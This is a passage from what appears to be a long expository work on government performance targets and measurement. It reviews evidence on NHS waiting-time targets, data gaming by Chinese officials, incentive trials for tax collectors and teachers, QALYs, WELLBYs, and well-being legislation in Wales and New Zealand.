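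Propper and colleagues found that English hospitals admitted about 11 per cent more planned patients than the Scottish trend predicted, without treating fewer emergencies or sending planned patients home sooner. This suggests that the hospitals did not shorten waits by cutting back on other care. Death rates within 30 days fell faster in England than in Scotland, both for heart attack patients and for admissions as a whole. The targets may not have caused the faster fall, because deaths were no lower at the English hospitals under most pressure to meet them.

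The team measured that pressure as the share of a hospital's waiting patients who would pass the limit within three months unless it treated them. A hospital near the top of the range admitted about 400 more planned patients a quarter than one near the bottom. It also removed about 180 more patients from the list and suspended about 70 more, which stopped their waiting time from counting. Some of these people had probably moved away, died or become too ill for surgery, so removing or suspending them may have been good record-keeping. Propper's team found no resulting harm, but their measures covered only treated patients, and someone wrongly removed from a list might never have been treated.

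More money also helped. Blunt (2015), in *Fact or Fiction?*, credits the success of targets in the 2000s to large budget increases and support from the centre as well as pressure, but blames the pressure for bullying and short-termism. Propper's team still found a fall in long waits after allowing for each country's health spending, though money and targets may each have made the other more effective.

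### The four-hour target

The four-hour target was harder to study because it applied to every English A&E department, leaving no hospitals without the target to show what would have happened otherwise. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) used data on all 155 hospital trusts to look for reduced effort on unmeasured work and for gaming that made waits look shorter than they were. Waits improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of these side effects, which critics had predicted.

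*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) estimated how much the four-hour target shortened emergency department visits. The economists used records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, when hospitals had to deal with 95 per cent of patients within four hours and could be fined about $300 for each late patient in a week when they missed the target. The number of patients leaving rose sharply just before four hours. The economists fitted a smooth curve to waits well away from the limit, under three hours or over six hours and 40 minutes, and used it to estimate how many patients would have left at each point in between without the target. They concluded that the target shortened affected patients' visits by an average of 19 minutes.

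Next they asked what happened to these patients. Patients who wait longer tend to be sicker, so the comparison has to allow for the change in the mix of people leaving before four hours when some of them are sped up. Suppose 1,000 patients leave in the fourth hour. Without the target, 700 of them would still have left then, and 2.5 per cent of those would have died within 30 days. The other 300 would have left later, and 3.5 per cent of those would have died within 30 days. The expected number of deaths is then 17.5 plus 10.5, or 28. If only 24 people die, the target has prevented four deaths.

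These numbers are invented, but the real estimate was similar, with about 14 per cent fewer deaths within 30 days among affected patients. After a year the reduction was about 3 per cent.

The method assumes that staff did not favour healthier patients when choosing whom to speed up. The economists tested this by comparing the age, sex and ambulance arrivals of patients who left just before four hours with the expected mix. Only sex differed, and only slightly. Staff might still have chosen patients based on characteristics missing from the records.

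The target also distorted admissions. Affected patients were 4.6 percentage points more likely to be admitted to a ward, but overall they received no more procedures and did not stay significantly longer in hospital. Gruber and colleagues concluded that hospitals made many of the extra admissions just to stop the waiting-time clock. The extra admissions raised the cost of care by about 5 per cent. The death rate fell most for the most serious conditions, where waits had also shortened most, but not where admissions had risen most. This suggests that faster care saved lives, though this part of the evidence is not causal, according to a summary on the economics website VoxEU.

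This result partly conflicts with Kelman and Friedman's. Their method may have been too coarse to detect placeholder admissions, or the practice may have become common only after 2006. Gruber's team estimated only the short-run effect of the four-hour limit, holding staffing and computer systems constant, so they did not measure the full effect of introducing the target.

The evidence of gaming and of real gains is easier to reconcile. Propper's team measured waits from a doctor's decision to admit a patient to the admission itself, so a hospital could not shorten them just by suspending someone from the list. More patients were getting treatment, and they were getting it sooner. The eye patients could still lose their sight without affecting these results, because the studies measured average effects and used deaths as their main measure of harm.

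### Mid Staffordshire

A more serious failure, at the Mid Staffordshire trust, became public in 2009. The trust had provided appalling care at Stafford Hospital between 2005 and 2009. Staff had left patients in soiled sheets and put water out of their reach. In A&E, receptionists with no medical training had decided how urgently new arrivals needed help. Robert Francis, a barrister, led a public inquiry into how this could have happened and reported in February 2013.

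The trust had cut staff to save money while applying for "foundation trust" status, which offered more independence and which it gained in 2008. Francis blamed the failures partly on managers who had put waiting-time targets, a balanced budget and foundation status ahead of acceptable care.

The inquiry could not separate the effect of the targets from that of the staff cuts, and one trust is weak evidence about the average hospital. The case does support Bevan and Hood's warning about judging the whole by the part that is measured. Relatives complained for years, and the hospital's high death rate led regulators to investigate in 2008. In Bevan and Hood's terms, the death rate was a "tin opener", a measure that should prompt investigation, but the trust's managers had attributed it to errors in coding records and did not look further.

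### Gaming the spending figures

Ministers would still have faced gaming if they had controlled budgets instead of results. Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* draws on official documents and more than 100 interviews to show that officials also game spending figures, mainly by moving spending from a category the rules discourage into one they favour.

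Their largest case is the Private Finance Initiative. Under this scheme a private company borrowed money to build, say, a hospital, and the government repaid it in annual instalments over 25 to 30 years. The company's borrowing did not count as government debt, even though taxpayers would cover it. New investment under the scheme peaked at £8.6 billion in 2007–08, and in 2016–17 the national accounts still left up to £33 billion of these liabilities out of government debt. Supporters also wanted the scheme to make contractors bear the cost of delays and overruns, so it was not purely an accounting device.

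The Ministry of Defence took advantage of new accounting rules that gave departments separate budgets for cash and for non-cash costs, such as the declining value of equipment. In early 2003 it planned to turn £1 billion a year of supposed savings on non-cash costs into cash it could spend. The Treasury attributed 35 per cent of the sum to accounting changes contrived to produce savings. In 2015 the government began to count war pensions, among other items, in the defence spending it reported to NATO, which helped it reach the alliance's guideline of 2 per cent of national income. NATO's rules allowed this, but it made the new figure hard to compare with earlier ones.

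These cases show that gaming could involve billions of pounds, but not what share of public spending it affected. Hood and Piotrowska point out that governments often respond by adding categories, which give officials new boundaries to exploit.

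## Experiments with incentives, monitoring and discretion, 2005 to 2022

Interviews and official documents can show researchers that officials gamed a figure, but rarely how much of a reported improvement was real. From the mid-2000s economists increasingly addressed this problem in two ways. Some searched official figures for patterns that were unlikely under honest reporting, as Jacob and Levitt had done with Chicago's answer sheets, or compared the figures with measurements that officials did not control. Others persuaded governments to run randomised trials, which used a lottery to choose the officials who would work under a new scheme. Officials inside and outside the scheme should otherwise be alike on average, so any later difference between them is probably due to the scheme. Researchers could also measure things that the scheme did not reward.

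### Ceilings for accidental deaths

Local officials in China compete for promotion, and their superiors judge them partly by numbers that the officials largely reported themselves for many years. In 2004 the central government began setting each province annual ceilings for deaths in several kinds of accident. Exceeding a ceiling could hurt officials' chances of promotion.

In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared reported deaths with the ceilings. In every category of accident, totals just below the ceiling were far more common than totals just above it, a break like the one at eight minutes in some English ambulance records. Real safety efforts may have contributed to this break, since an official who sees the total nearing the ceiling in November can close dangerous mines until January. But precautions are too imprecise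 to explain such a sharp break, which suggests that officials also manipulated the figures.

Reported deaths fell more in provinces that also tied city officials' promotion to safety. The extra pressure may have saved lives or given more people a reason to hide deaths, and the reported figures alone are not enough to tell which. Fisman and Wang also looked for a ratchet effect. A province with more deaths one year tended to get a higher ceiling the next, so officials could have gained by overstating deaths, but the two researchers found no sign that they did.

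In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman declined to call strong incentives good or bad. He advised anyone designing them for safety inspectors to imagine being an inspector and work out how they could make workplaces safer and how they could manipulate the count.

### Blue-sky days

City officials had a similar reason to adjust air-quality readings. The government counted "blue-sky days", on which an air pollution index stayed within a limit of 100. The index depended on whichever of three pollutants was worst that day, usually PM10, which consists of particles up to 10 micrometres across. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the formula that converted these days into points between 2006 and 2010:

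points = 20 × (p − 0.30) / 0.55

Here p is the share of blue-sky days in the year. A city scored zero if p was below 30 per cent and the full 20 points if it was above 85 per cent. A city with 74 per cent scored 16. Each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point. The easiest way to gain one was to report a reading just over the limit as slightly lower, a change nobody was likely to notice.

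Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily air-pollution readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. A city could honestly gain blue-sky days by closing factories, which would move many readings below the limit. But the weather varies too much for a city to land just inside the limit repeatedly, so the number of days at each pollution level should change gradually around it. In about half the cities, the number of days dropped suddenly just above the PM10 limit. Chance alone would produce such a drop in roughly one city in twenty. Readings for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted as blue-sky, showed no such drop. Suspicious reports were most common on days with good visibility and little wind, when a false figure was hardest to spot.

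The rules required only 12 hours of valid PM10 readings a day, so officials could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment instead of inventing numbers.

The test can detect only manipulation around the cut-off, so a city that subtracted 50 micrograms from every reading would pass. It also cannot show how far the reported figures were from the truth, which requires a second measurement.

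### Automatic monitors

The US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly pollution readings in 2008. They were typically higher than the official ones, and public trust in the official figures fell. Between 2012 and 2014 the central government connected cities' monitors to a national network. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, but they now sent their readings straight to the ministry and the public. Software flagged stations whose readings differed from those of nearby stations, and a daily average required 20 hours of data.

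In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2020), Greenstone, He and colleagues compared readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average level afterwards. Satellite measurements of haze did not change then, so the air had not become dirtier. Some cities chose when to switch and might have picked a date that would hide the jump, but in cities that waited for the government's deadline it was larger, at 57 micrograms. Reported levels stayed higher for at least a year, and readings no longer clustered below the cut-offs.

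Greenstone and colleagues tested 74 cities separately and found clear underreporting in 33. It tended to be worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had found the strongest signs of manipulation in richer cities. Ghanem and Zhang's ranking reflects how certain they were of a break at the cut-off, while Greenstone and colleagues estimated how much cities underreported overall, which may explain the disagreement.

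The false figures probably led people to protect themselves less than they would have with accurate ones. After the switch, online searches for face masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by nearly a fifth. The government also publicised air pollution more at the same time, so these increases cannot be attributed to better data alone.

Automation made it much harder for officials to alter or omit readings sent to Beijing, but it could not ensure that sensors sampled the air people breathed. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) describes the arrest of five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors. That December, China's top court and prosecutors made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime. A comparison covering 2015 to 2017, described in RT Magazine's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report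 Air Pollution in China*, still found significant differences between readings from local governments' stations and American ones in five cities. The stations are in different places, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in air quality.

Better monitoring also could not correct a poor choice of measure. China's air standards did not cover PM2.5, the finer particles that do much of the damage to health, until 2012, so a city could have reported accurately and still ignored these particles. Stricter monitoring may also have encouraged false reporting elsewhere, since *E vs G*, a 2025 conference paper, links the new monitors to companies' manipulation of their reported earnings.

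### Paying tax collectors in Punjab

Trials of pay could test the multitask model's warning that a reward for one task draws effort away from others. In the Pakistani province of Punjab, a team of three officials assesses property tax in each area, or circle. Salaries were low, few people checked the teams' work, and owners often paid bribes for a smaller bill. For *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken worked with the provincial government to assign 218 of its 482 circles by lottery to one of three bonus schemes for up to two years. On average a team received 30 per cent of what it collected above a benchmark based on past revenue, and many officials doubled their salaries.

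| Scheme | What the bonus depended on | Effect on current-year tax revenue | Effect on taxpayers' rating of the service, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Revenue above the benchmark | +16% | +0.01 |
| Revenue plus | The same, adjusted up or down after a survey of taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments | +8% | +0.04 |
| Flexible bonus | A wider set of criteria, with subjective adjustments by the department | +4% | −0.06 |

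The flexible bonus's effect on revenue and the first two effects on ratings are too small to distinguish from zero. Rewarding good service as well as revenue may have improved service slightly, but it roughly halved the gain in current-year revenue. The scheme that relied most on managers' judgement did worst on both revenue and service. Khan and colleagues suggest that officials respond better to a clear formula, especially where they may not trust their superiors to apply a vague one fairly.

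The extra money came from very few properties. Inspectors in the bonus schemes added about 74 more properties per circle to the tax rolls than other inspectors did, equal to 3 per cent of taxable properties. More than half of the added properties were built before 2011, and inspectors had probably known about them.

Most other owners paid no more tax but reported higher bribes. The going rate rose by about 594 rupees (6 dollars), or 32 per cent. An invented example shows how a bonus can produce both results. An inspector offers to cut an owner's tax bill from 10,000 rupees to 4,000, saving the owner 6,000. The inspector wants at least 3,000 for taking the risk. With a 30 per cent bonus, the inspector's team also gives up 1,800 by cutting the bill, so the lowest acceptable bribe rises to 4,800. The owner still gains by paying it, and the government gets nothing extra. But if the property is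 a conspicuous shop and the inspector wants 5,000 for the risk, the lowest acceptable bribe rises to 6,800. That is more than the owner would save, so the owner pays the full tax.

The bribe figures are less certain than the revenue figures, which the researchers checked against bank receipts. Few people would say in a pilot survey whether they had paid a bribe, so the interviewers asked what owners of similar properties usually paid. The estimated increase is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a fairly weak standard. The survey found no general fall in satisfaction, perhaps because owners whose bribes secured low tax bills were content with the result.

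### Paying teachers in India and Kenya

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a trial in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India. A lottery assigned 100 schools to bonuses based on the results of each teacher's own pupils, 100 to bonuses based on the whole school's results, and 100 to no bonus. In the first year, a teacher received 500 rupees for every percentage point of improvement in average maths and language scores beyond the first five. A gain of nine points earned 2,000 rupees, about a quarter of a month's salary.

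The researchers designed the scheme to avoid problems that others had found in American schools. Every pupil's improvement counted towards the average, so teachers had less reason to concentrate on those near a pass mark. A pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, which discouraged teachers from keeping weak pupils away. Outside teams ran the tests and marked them centrally. If scores fell, the next year's target stayed where it was, so a teacher could not lower it by having a bad year. Some test questions presented familiar material in an unfamiliar form.

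After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. The average, 0.22, was about as large as the rise in American fourth-grade maths scores under No Child Left Behind. They did better on questions that no earlier test had used, and on both routine and unfamiliar ones. They were also ahead by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies, which did not count towards the bonuses. Individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 and school-wide bonuses by 0.15, though the difference is only weakly significant. Two cases of cheating came to light in the second year, and the researchers excluded them.

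The Kenyan trial had less encouraging results. It randomly assigned 50 of 100 rural schools to offer teachers rewards for exam scores, with the other 50 as controls (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2012, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*). As in India, the scheme penalised teachers when pupils missed the exams, and more pupils took them. The researchers' earlier article, *Teacher Incentives*, reports that scores rose on the exams that counted towards the rewards but not on unrelated ones. The gains did not outlast the programme.

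Teachers in the two countries seem to have responded differently. In Kenya they held more exam preparation sessions but set no more homework. Coaching can raise marks on one exam without teaching pupils much they can use elsewhere. In India they taught more, and more effectively, when they were in class. Teachers did not come to school more often in either country.

The gains in science and social studies seem to have come through better language and maths skills. Muralidharan and Sundararaman calculated how far each pupil's maths and language scores exceeded what earlier scores and family background would predict. Pupils who exceeded the prediction also tended to do better in science and social studies, whether or not their school had bonuses. Once the researchers allowed for this link, the bonuses had almost no further effect on those subjects. In the multitask model's terms, work on the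 rewarded subjects helped the others instead of competing with them.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman also thought that bonuses carried unusually little risk of harming teaching in Indian schools. An earlier survey had found a quarter of the country's teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching, so a bonus could greatly increase total effort before it took much away from other work. Exams are also so central to Indian schooling that preparing for them may differ little from ordinary good teaching.

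These reasons are plausible, but comparing two trials cannot prove them, because the trials differed in their tests, their rewards and much else. The difference in how long the gains lasted is even weaker evidence. Muralidharan and Sundararaman pointed out that the effects of almost all education programmes fade once the programmes end, and their results cover two years in which teachers were still earning bonuses. They also cite trials in New York and Tennessee in which performance pay had no effect on learning.

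### Giving officials more discretion

*Discretion* is officials' freedom to decide cases by judgement instead of following a fixed rule or number. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger studied it in Nigeria's civil service. They combined records of about 4,700 public projects, such as wells and clinics, with a survey of how managers ran the 63 organisations responsible for them. They scored each organisation on the autonomy it gave staff and, separately, on its use of incentives and monitoring.

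Project completion rates were 18 per cent higher in organisations one standard deviation higher on autonomy, and 14 per cent lower in those one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring. Rasul and Rogger suggest that officials had many tasks, that the incentives were poorly targeted, and that subjective appraisals encouraged staff to please their superiors instead of finishing projects. The study was not an experiment, so the differences may have other causes. Organisations may give capable staff more autonomy, and may monitor staff more closely when projects are failing.

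A trial in Punjab avoided this problem by assigning discretion at random. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat describe it in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021). They worked with about 600 officials who bought supplies for public offices in 26 districts. Government accountants had to approve the purchases, and some held up approval until the end of the financial year. Suppliers who expect to wait months for payment have good reason to charge more.

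One group of officials received more authority, including cash they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents accountants could demand. A second group could earn a bonus for good value, and a third got both. The researchers studied mainly standard goods, such as paper and pens, and recorded their features in detail so that they could tell a bargain from an inferior product.

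Extra authority alone cut prices by about 9 per cent without lowering quality. Its effect was largest where accountants had tended to delay approvals. Bonuses alone did little on average, but they lowered prices where accountants approved purchases promptly. The accountants' checks were meant to prevent corruption, but in this trial they seem to have cost more than they saved. That may not be true of hospital equipment or road contracts, where prices are harder to compare and a dishonest buyer can steal far more. Over a longer period, officials might also learn to abuse their new authority.

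In *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), Dan Honig examined when aid agencies should let field staff decide how to run projects. He analysed ratings of more than 14,000 projects from nine agencies and compared pairs of American and British projects in Liberia and South Africa. In less stable countries, ratings fell further for agencies that gave their staff little freedom than for those that gave them more. Freedom was also more useful in work whose results are hard to verify, such as helping a ministry to manage its staff. It brought no clear advantage in road building, where managers can measure progress from a distance by counting the kilometres built.

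The agencies mostly rated their own projects, and they differed in other ways besides how much freedom they gave their staff. Honig partly addressed these problems by comparing how each agency's results changed between settings, since an agency that always rates its own projects generously would do so everywhere. The comparison does not rule out that the agencies that gave more freedom also had staff better suited to unstable countries.

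### When pay, monitoring and discretion worked

Bonuses raised tax revenue in Punjab but did much less for purchasing in the same province. A tax inspector could increase revenue by adding a house to the register, but a purchasing officer still had to wait for the accountants. Bonuses worked best where officials controlled the result, somebody independent could verify it, and the easiest way to raise it also served the goal. The scheme for Indian teachers met all three conditions. In Kenya, teachers could easily raise exam scores by coaching, which didn't serve the goal very well. The scheme for Punjab's tax inspectors met the first two conditions, but bribery shifted some of the cost to taxpayers, so a government that cares about bribes as well as revenue might reasonably decide against it.

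Monitoring did the most good in China, where instruments could measure pollution directly and send the readings before anyone with a stake in them could interfere. The accountants in Punjab also monitored, but they checked paperwork, and their delays raised the prices the government paid, even though they were supposed to protect public money.

Discretion was most useful where approvals caused delay or where staff on the spot knew much more than their superiors. The purchasing trial is the strongest evidence for discretion because a lottery decided which officers received it. Those officers gained freedom over how they bought things, while the researchers kept measuring what they paid. Honig's aid workers often had no comparable measure of their performance, so their agencies had to rely more on choosing people whose judgement they trusted.

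## Health gain and well-being as measures of public success, 1999 to 2026

The trials of bonuses and discretion each dealt with one kind of result, such as tax revenue, test scores or the price of paper. A health minister choosing between a cancer drug and more hip operations has to compare different kinds. British officials have tried to make such comparisons by measuring what people gain, first in health and later in well-being generally. Wales and New Zealand went further and wrote well-being into law.

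### Quality-adjusted life years

The *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) combines how long people live with how healthy they are. Each year of life counts in proportion to its quality, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The quality scores come from surveys in which members of the public say, for example, how much shorter a life they would accept to avoid constant pain.

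Suppose patients on the present treatment live three years at a quality of 0.6, which makes 1.8 QALYs. A new drug would give them four years at 0.75, or 3 QALYs, so each patient gains 1.2. If the drug costs £28,800 more per patient, then

extra cost per QALY = £28,800 / 1.2 = £24,000

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which the government set up in 1999, compares this figure with a threshold when it advises on medicines for the NHS in England. For about twenty years, its standard range was £20,000 to £30,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a medicine had to cost less than £20,000 per QALY for a routine recommendation. Between £20,000 and £30,000, committees also considered factors such as uncertainty in the evidence. Above £30,000, a medicine did not count as cost-effective. On 1 April 2026 the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000, so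 the drug in the example would no longer need extra arguments.

This measure affects which medicines the NHS funds, because the NHS normally has to pay for those that NICE recommends in these appraisals. NICE uses a higher range for very rare diseases, £100,000 to £300,000, and also allows higher prices for some severe illnesses.

Ridley and Simon had asked whether a health department should count an old person's life the same as a child's. Under the QALY, a year in a given state of health counts the same for everybody, so saving a child usually counts for more than saving an old person. Critics object that extending a disabled person's life can earn fewer QALYs than extending a healthy person's. Defenders usually reply that somebody has to choose between the drug and the hip operations anyway, and that a published method lets outsiders see how the choice is made. The exceptions for rare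 and severe diseases suggest that ministers and NICE do not regard all QALYs as equally valuable.

### The price of a higher threshold

The government agreed to raise the threshold as part of a trade deal on medicines with the United States, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026). NICE was already recommending 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluated, about 70 a year, and expected the change to add three to five a year.

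Health economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the NHS gained a QALY for about every £13,000 it spent on existing care. If that is still roughly right, the NHS gives up more than two QALYs elsewhere when it pays £30,000 for one from a new drug, unless the Treasury adds to the budget. The patients who lose are hard to identify, while those who need the drug can campaign for it. Companies can also use a published threshold to judge how high a price they can ask.

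NICE said the new range was also meant to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy, benefits that QALYs do not measure. The Department of Health proposed a new power for the health secretary to direct NICE on the threshold, and NICE accepted that an elected government should decide how much the health service spends. This division of responsibility is fair, but it makes the threshold partly a political choice and partly an estimate of what health is worth.

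### Well-being-adjusted life years

QALYs leave out much of what a library or an employment office does for people. In 2021 the UK Treasury published *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, by MacLennan, Stead and Little, which set out a broader unit, the *well-being-adjusted life year* (WELLBY). One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year.

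Suppose a programme raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.3 points for two years:

1,000 × 0.3 × 2 = 600 WELLBYs

*Measuring life satisfaction*, by the British housing charity HACT, gives the official value as £13,000 per WELLBY, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The programme's benefit is therefore £7.8 million, with a range from £6 million to £9.6 million. The low value is based on the Treasury's value for a QALY, and the high one on research into how life satisfaction varies with income. If the programme cost £5 million, its benefit would exceed its cost at any of these values, but if it cost £8 million, the result would depend on which value the analyst used. *Social impact made simpler* (2024), by the consultancy State of Life, puts the value updated for inflation at £15,300, which would raise the benefit to about £9.2 million.

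The total does not show who gains. The programme would also score 600 if it raised 100 people by three points each for two years, perhaps by lifting them out of depression. Many people would think that more valuable than a small improvement for 1,000. Analysts can report the distribution next to the total, but ministers then have to weigh one against the other.

A second objection is that people may use the scale differently over time. Someone who finds a job may start comparing their life with the lives of better-paid colleagues and still answer 6, even though they don't want to be unemployed again. Evaluators can correct for drift that affects everybody by surveying similar people outside the programme at the same time. This doesn't help if the programme itself changes what people mean by a 6.

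A Scottish Government evaluation used WELLBYs to value moving people from unemployment into work. It relied on large household surveys, in which people in work were more satisfied with their lives, even after allowing for income. This gap may be partly due to other differences between people who find work and those who do not.

WELLBYs have no equivalent of NICE's threshold. They are one figure among many in a business case, and ministers may approve a project that scores badly, so it is hard to identify decisions that the measure changed. The Treasury has still kept it in use. In June 2026, an MP asked whether the 2021 guidance would be updated. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, replied that February's new edition of the main appraisal manual had reaffirmed the importance of well-being, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

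### From national income to national well-being

Governments had long judged a country's progress mainly by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what its economy produces. In 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy of France asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on the shortcomings of this measure. Their 2009 report recommended measuring household income and how it is shared, health, education, work, social ties, security, and people's own ratings of their lives. It treated sustainability separately, because a country can live well for years by using up resources such as forests.

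The commission was wary of a single total. It pointed out that a dial combining a car's speed with the fuel left in its tank would be of no use to the driver. This argument is good against one national score but weaker against the QALY, because a health service with a fixed budget can't avoid trading one benefit for another. The report's clearest influence was on statistics. Britain's statistical office, for example, began asking people about their life satisfaction in 2011. National statistics do not oblige any ministry to act, and Wales tried to change this.

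### The Welsh law

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 set seven goals, including a healthier, a more equal and a more prosperous Wales. Public bodies must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to these goals and take reasonable steps to meet those objectives. They must also think long term, try to prevent problems, and involve the public. A commissioner advises public bodies, and the Auditor General examines how they apply the law.

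A dispute over a motorway soon showed how much room for interpretation this left. The Welsh Government wanted to build a 14-mile relief road for the M4, and Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued that the plan did not fit the Act. The government called her suggestions "wholly unwarranted", as Clark (2018) reported in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*. In June 2019 a new first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road. According to Senedd Research's *Black route blocked*, he would have refused it even if Wales could have afforded it, because he gave the damage to protected wetlands more weight than the planning inspector had. Howe welcomed the decision, but Clark (2019), in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*, reported that she and the government still disagreed fundamentally about what the Act meant. It is therefore hard to say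 how much the Act affected the outcome.

The link to later roads policy is clearer. Parkin, a transport researcher, traces the policy's foundations to the Act. In its response to a review of road schemes, the Welsh Government set out tests under which designers should minimise carbon emissions, avoid adding road capacity and protect ecologically valuable sites. An engineer can check a design against these tests much more easily than against the goal of "a resilient Wales".

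In Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025), the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, found that the Act was influencing long-term plans and some daily decisions, and that most bodies had built their well-being objectives into their main strategies. But some had barely considered the Act, health bodies had more left to do than most, and few bodies applied it fully to budgets, staffing and buildings. He concluded that the Act was not driving the system-wide change intended.

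The Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee reached a similar view in *Fit for the Future* (2026). Witnesses told it that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. National indicators track progress towards the seven goals, but public bodies do not have to use them when they judge their own work. The commissioner has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

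Defenders of the Act, including several health and environmental officials, told the committee that tougher enforcement could replace cooperation with box-ticking. Their concern is reasonable, given what happened to English hospitals under threat of punishment. But critics already complained of box-ticking under the gentler approach, and the committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges. Supporters also said that ten years was too short to judge a law about future generations. That may be true of progress towards the seven goals, but auditors can already see whether an organisation uses the Act when it sets a budget.

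### New Zealand's Wellbeing Budget

New Zealand tried to bring well-being into its budget. Its Treasury developed the Living Standards Framework during the 2010s. The 2018 version covered twelve areas of present well-being, such as health, housing and social connections, and four kinds of wealth that support future well-being, including the natural environment and people's skills. For the 2019 Wellbeing Budget, Jacinda Ardern's government chose five priorities, and ministers seeking money had to explain how their proposals would serve those priorities. The best-known result was a mental health package of about NZ$1.9 billion. An official inquiry had called for better mental health care a few months earlier, so the government might have spent much of this money anyway.

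A 2020 law required every later government to state well-being objectives for its budget and explain how they had guided its decisions. The Treasury also had to report on the nation's well-being at least every four years. The requirement to state objectives does not constrain governments much, because they can meet it by declaring that their existing policy goals are also their well-being objectives, as a new centre-right government did in 2024.

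New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) recommended repealing the well-being duties. It cited an assessment by Derek Gill, who found that well-being budgeting had made no appreciable difference to major budget decisions, though it had affected a few small programmes. This is one expert's judgement, and the Treasury had an interest in repeal because it would no longer have to produce a report. The Treasury's own review panel criticised the lack of public consultation. The New Zealand Council of Christian Social Services (2025) argued for keeping the duties and quoted the Treasury's earlier view that well-being analysis was "economics done well". Parliament repealed the duties in the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*, with effect from 1 July. Governments may still set well-being objectives.

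### New Zealand's ten results and nine targets

New Zealand had also tried a narrower approach. In 2012 John Key's government chose ten results to reach in about five years, including fewer people on benefits for long periods, less reoffending and more young people with school qualifications. Most of the results depended on several agencies, so the government made the agencies' chief executives jointly responsible for them. In 2017 Rodney Scott and Ross Boyd, who studied the programme as officials, reported progress on all ten problems. Reoffending fell at first, then rose again and missed its target. There was no similar country without the programme for comparison, so the improvements cannot all be credited to it. Ardern's government dropped the targets in 2018.

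Christopher Luxon's government set nine new targets in 2024, most of them for 2030. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), each target has one lead minister and one lead chief executive, who work with other agencies where necessary. The table combines the latest figures from DPMC's *Target Quarterly Report Summary and Fact Sheets* (2026) with newer hospital figures from the New Zealand Government's *Health targets* (2026).

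| Target | Starting figure (2023 unless stated) | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of emergency patients leave the department within six hours | 68% | 76.3% |
| 95% wait less than four months for planned treatment | 62% | 72.6% |
| Fewer than 900 serious and persistent young offenders | 1,100 | 814 |
| 165,000 victims of violent crime | 185,000 | 147,577 |
| 140,000 people on Jobseeker Support | 190,000 | 218,500 |
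| 80% of pupils attend more than 90% of the term | 47% | 64.3% |
| 80% of Year 8 pupils at the expected level | Reading 47%, writing 24% (2024), maths 22% | Reading 45%, writing 28%, maths 24% (all 2025) |
| Fewer than 800 households in emergency housing | 3,141 | 459 |
| Net emissions within 290 megatonnes for 2022–25 and 305 for 2026–30 | None | Projected 282.3 and 301.4 |

Three of the figures are already better than their targets. The violent crime figure comes from a survey of the public, so police cannot lower it by leaving crimes out of their records, as the American forces in Campbell's account did. It rose by about 8,800 in the latest quarter, and survey estimates vary by chance.

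The emergency housing figure needs more caution because it is a poor measure of homelessness. Part of the fall is due to 1,128 priority households moving into social housing since May 2024. But RNZ (2025), the public broadcaster, reported that the number of people living in cars, parks or streets in Auckland rose from 426 to 653 in three months, and those people do not count towards the target. The Auckland figures do not prove that officials pushed anyone out of emergency housing.

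No agency fully controls the number of people on Jobseeker Support, which depends heavily on the economy. In the quarter to June 2026 the total rose by 3,300, although 1,400 more people left the benefit for work than in the same quarter a year earlier. The employment service may have improved even though the total moved further from its target, or there may have been more claimants who could find jobs. Making agencies jointly responsible for such outcomes, as in 2012, gives them a reason to cooperate but no more control over the economy.

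The hospital targets are easier to control but further from what patients need. The New Zealand economist Easton warned in *Notes on Targeting* (2023) that hospitals can game such targets, for example by doing many simple operations instead of a few complex ones. He preferred to follow more indicators and interpret them with judgement. The government blames the earlier decline in care on Labour's removal of health targets, but the pandemic occurred in the same period, so the timing is weak evidence for that claim.

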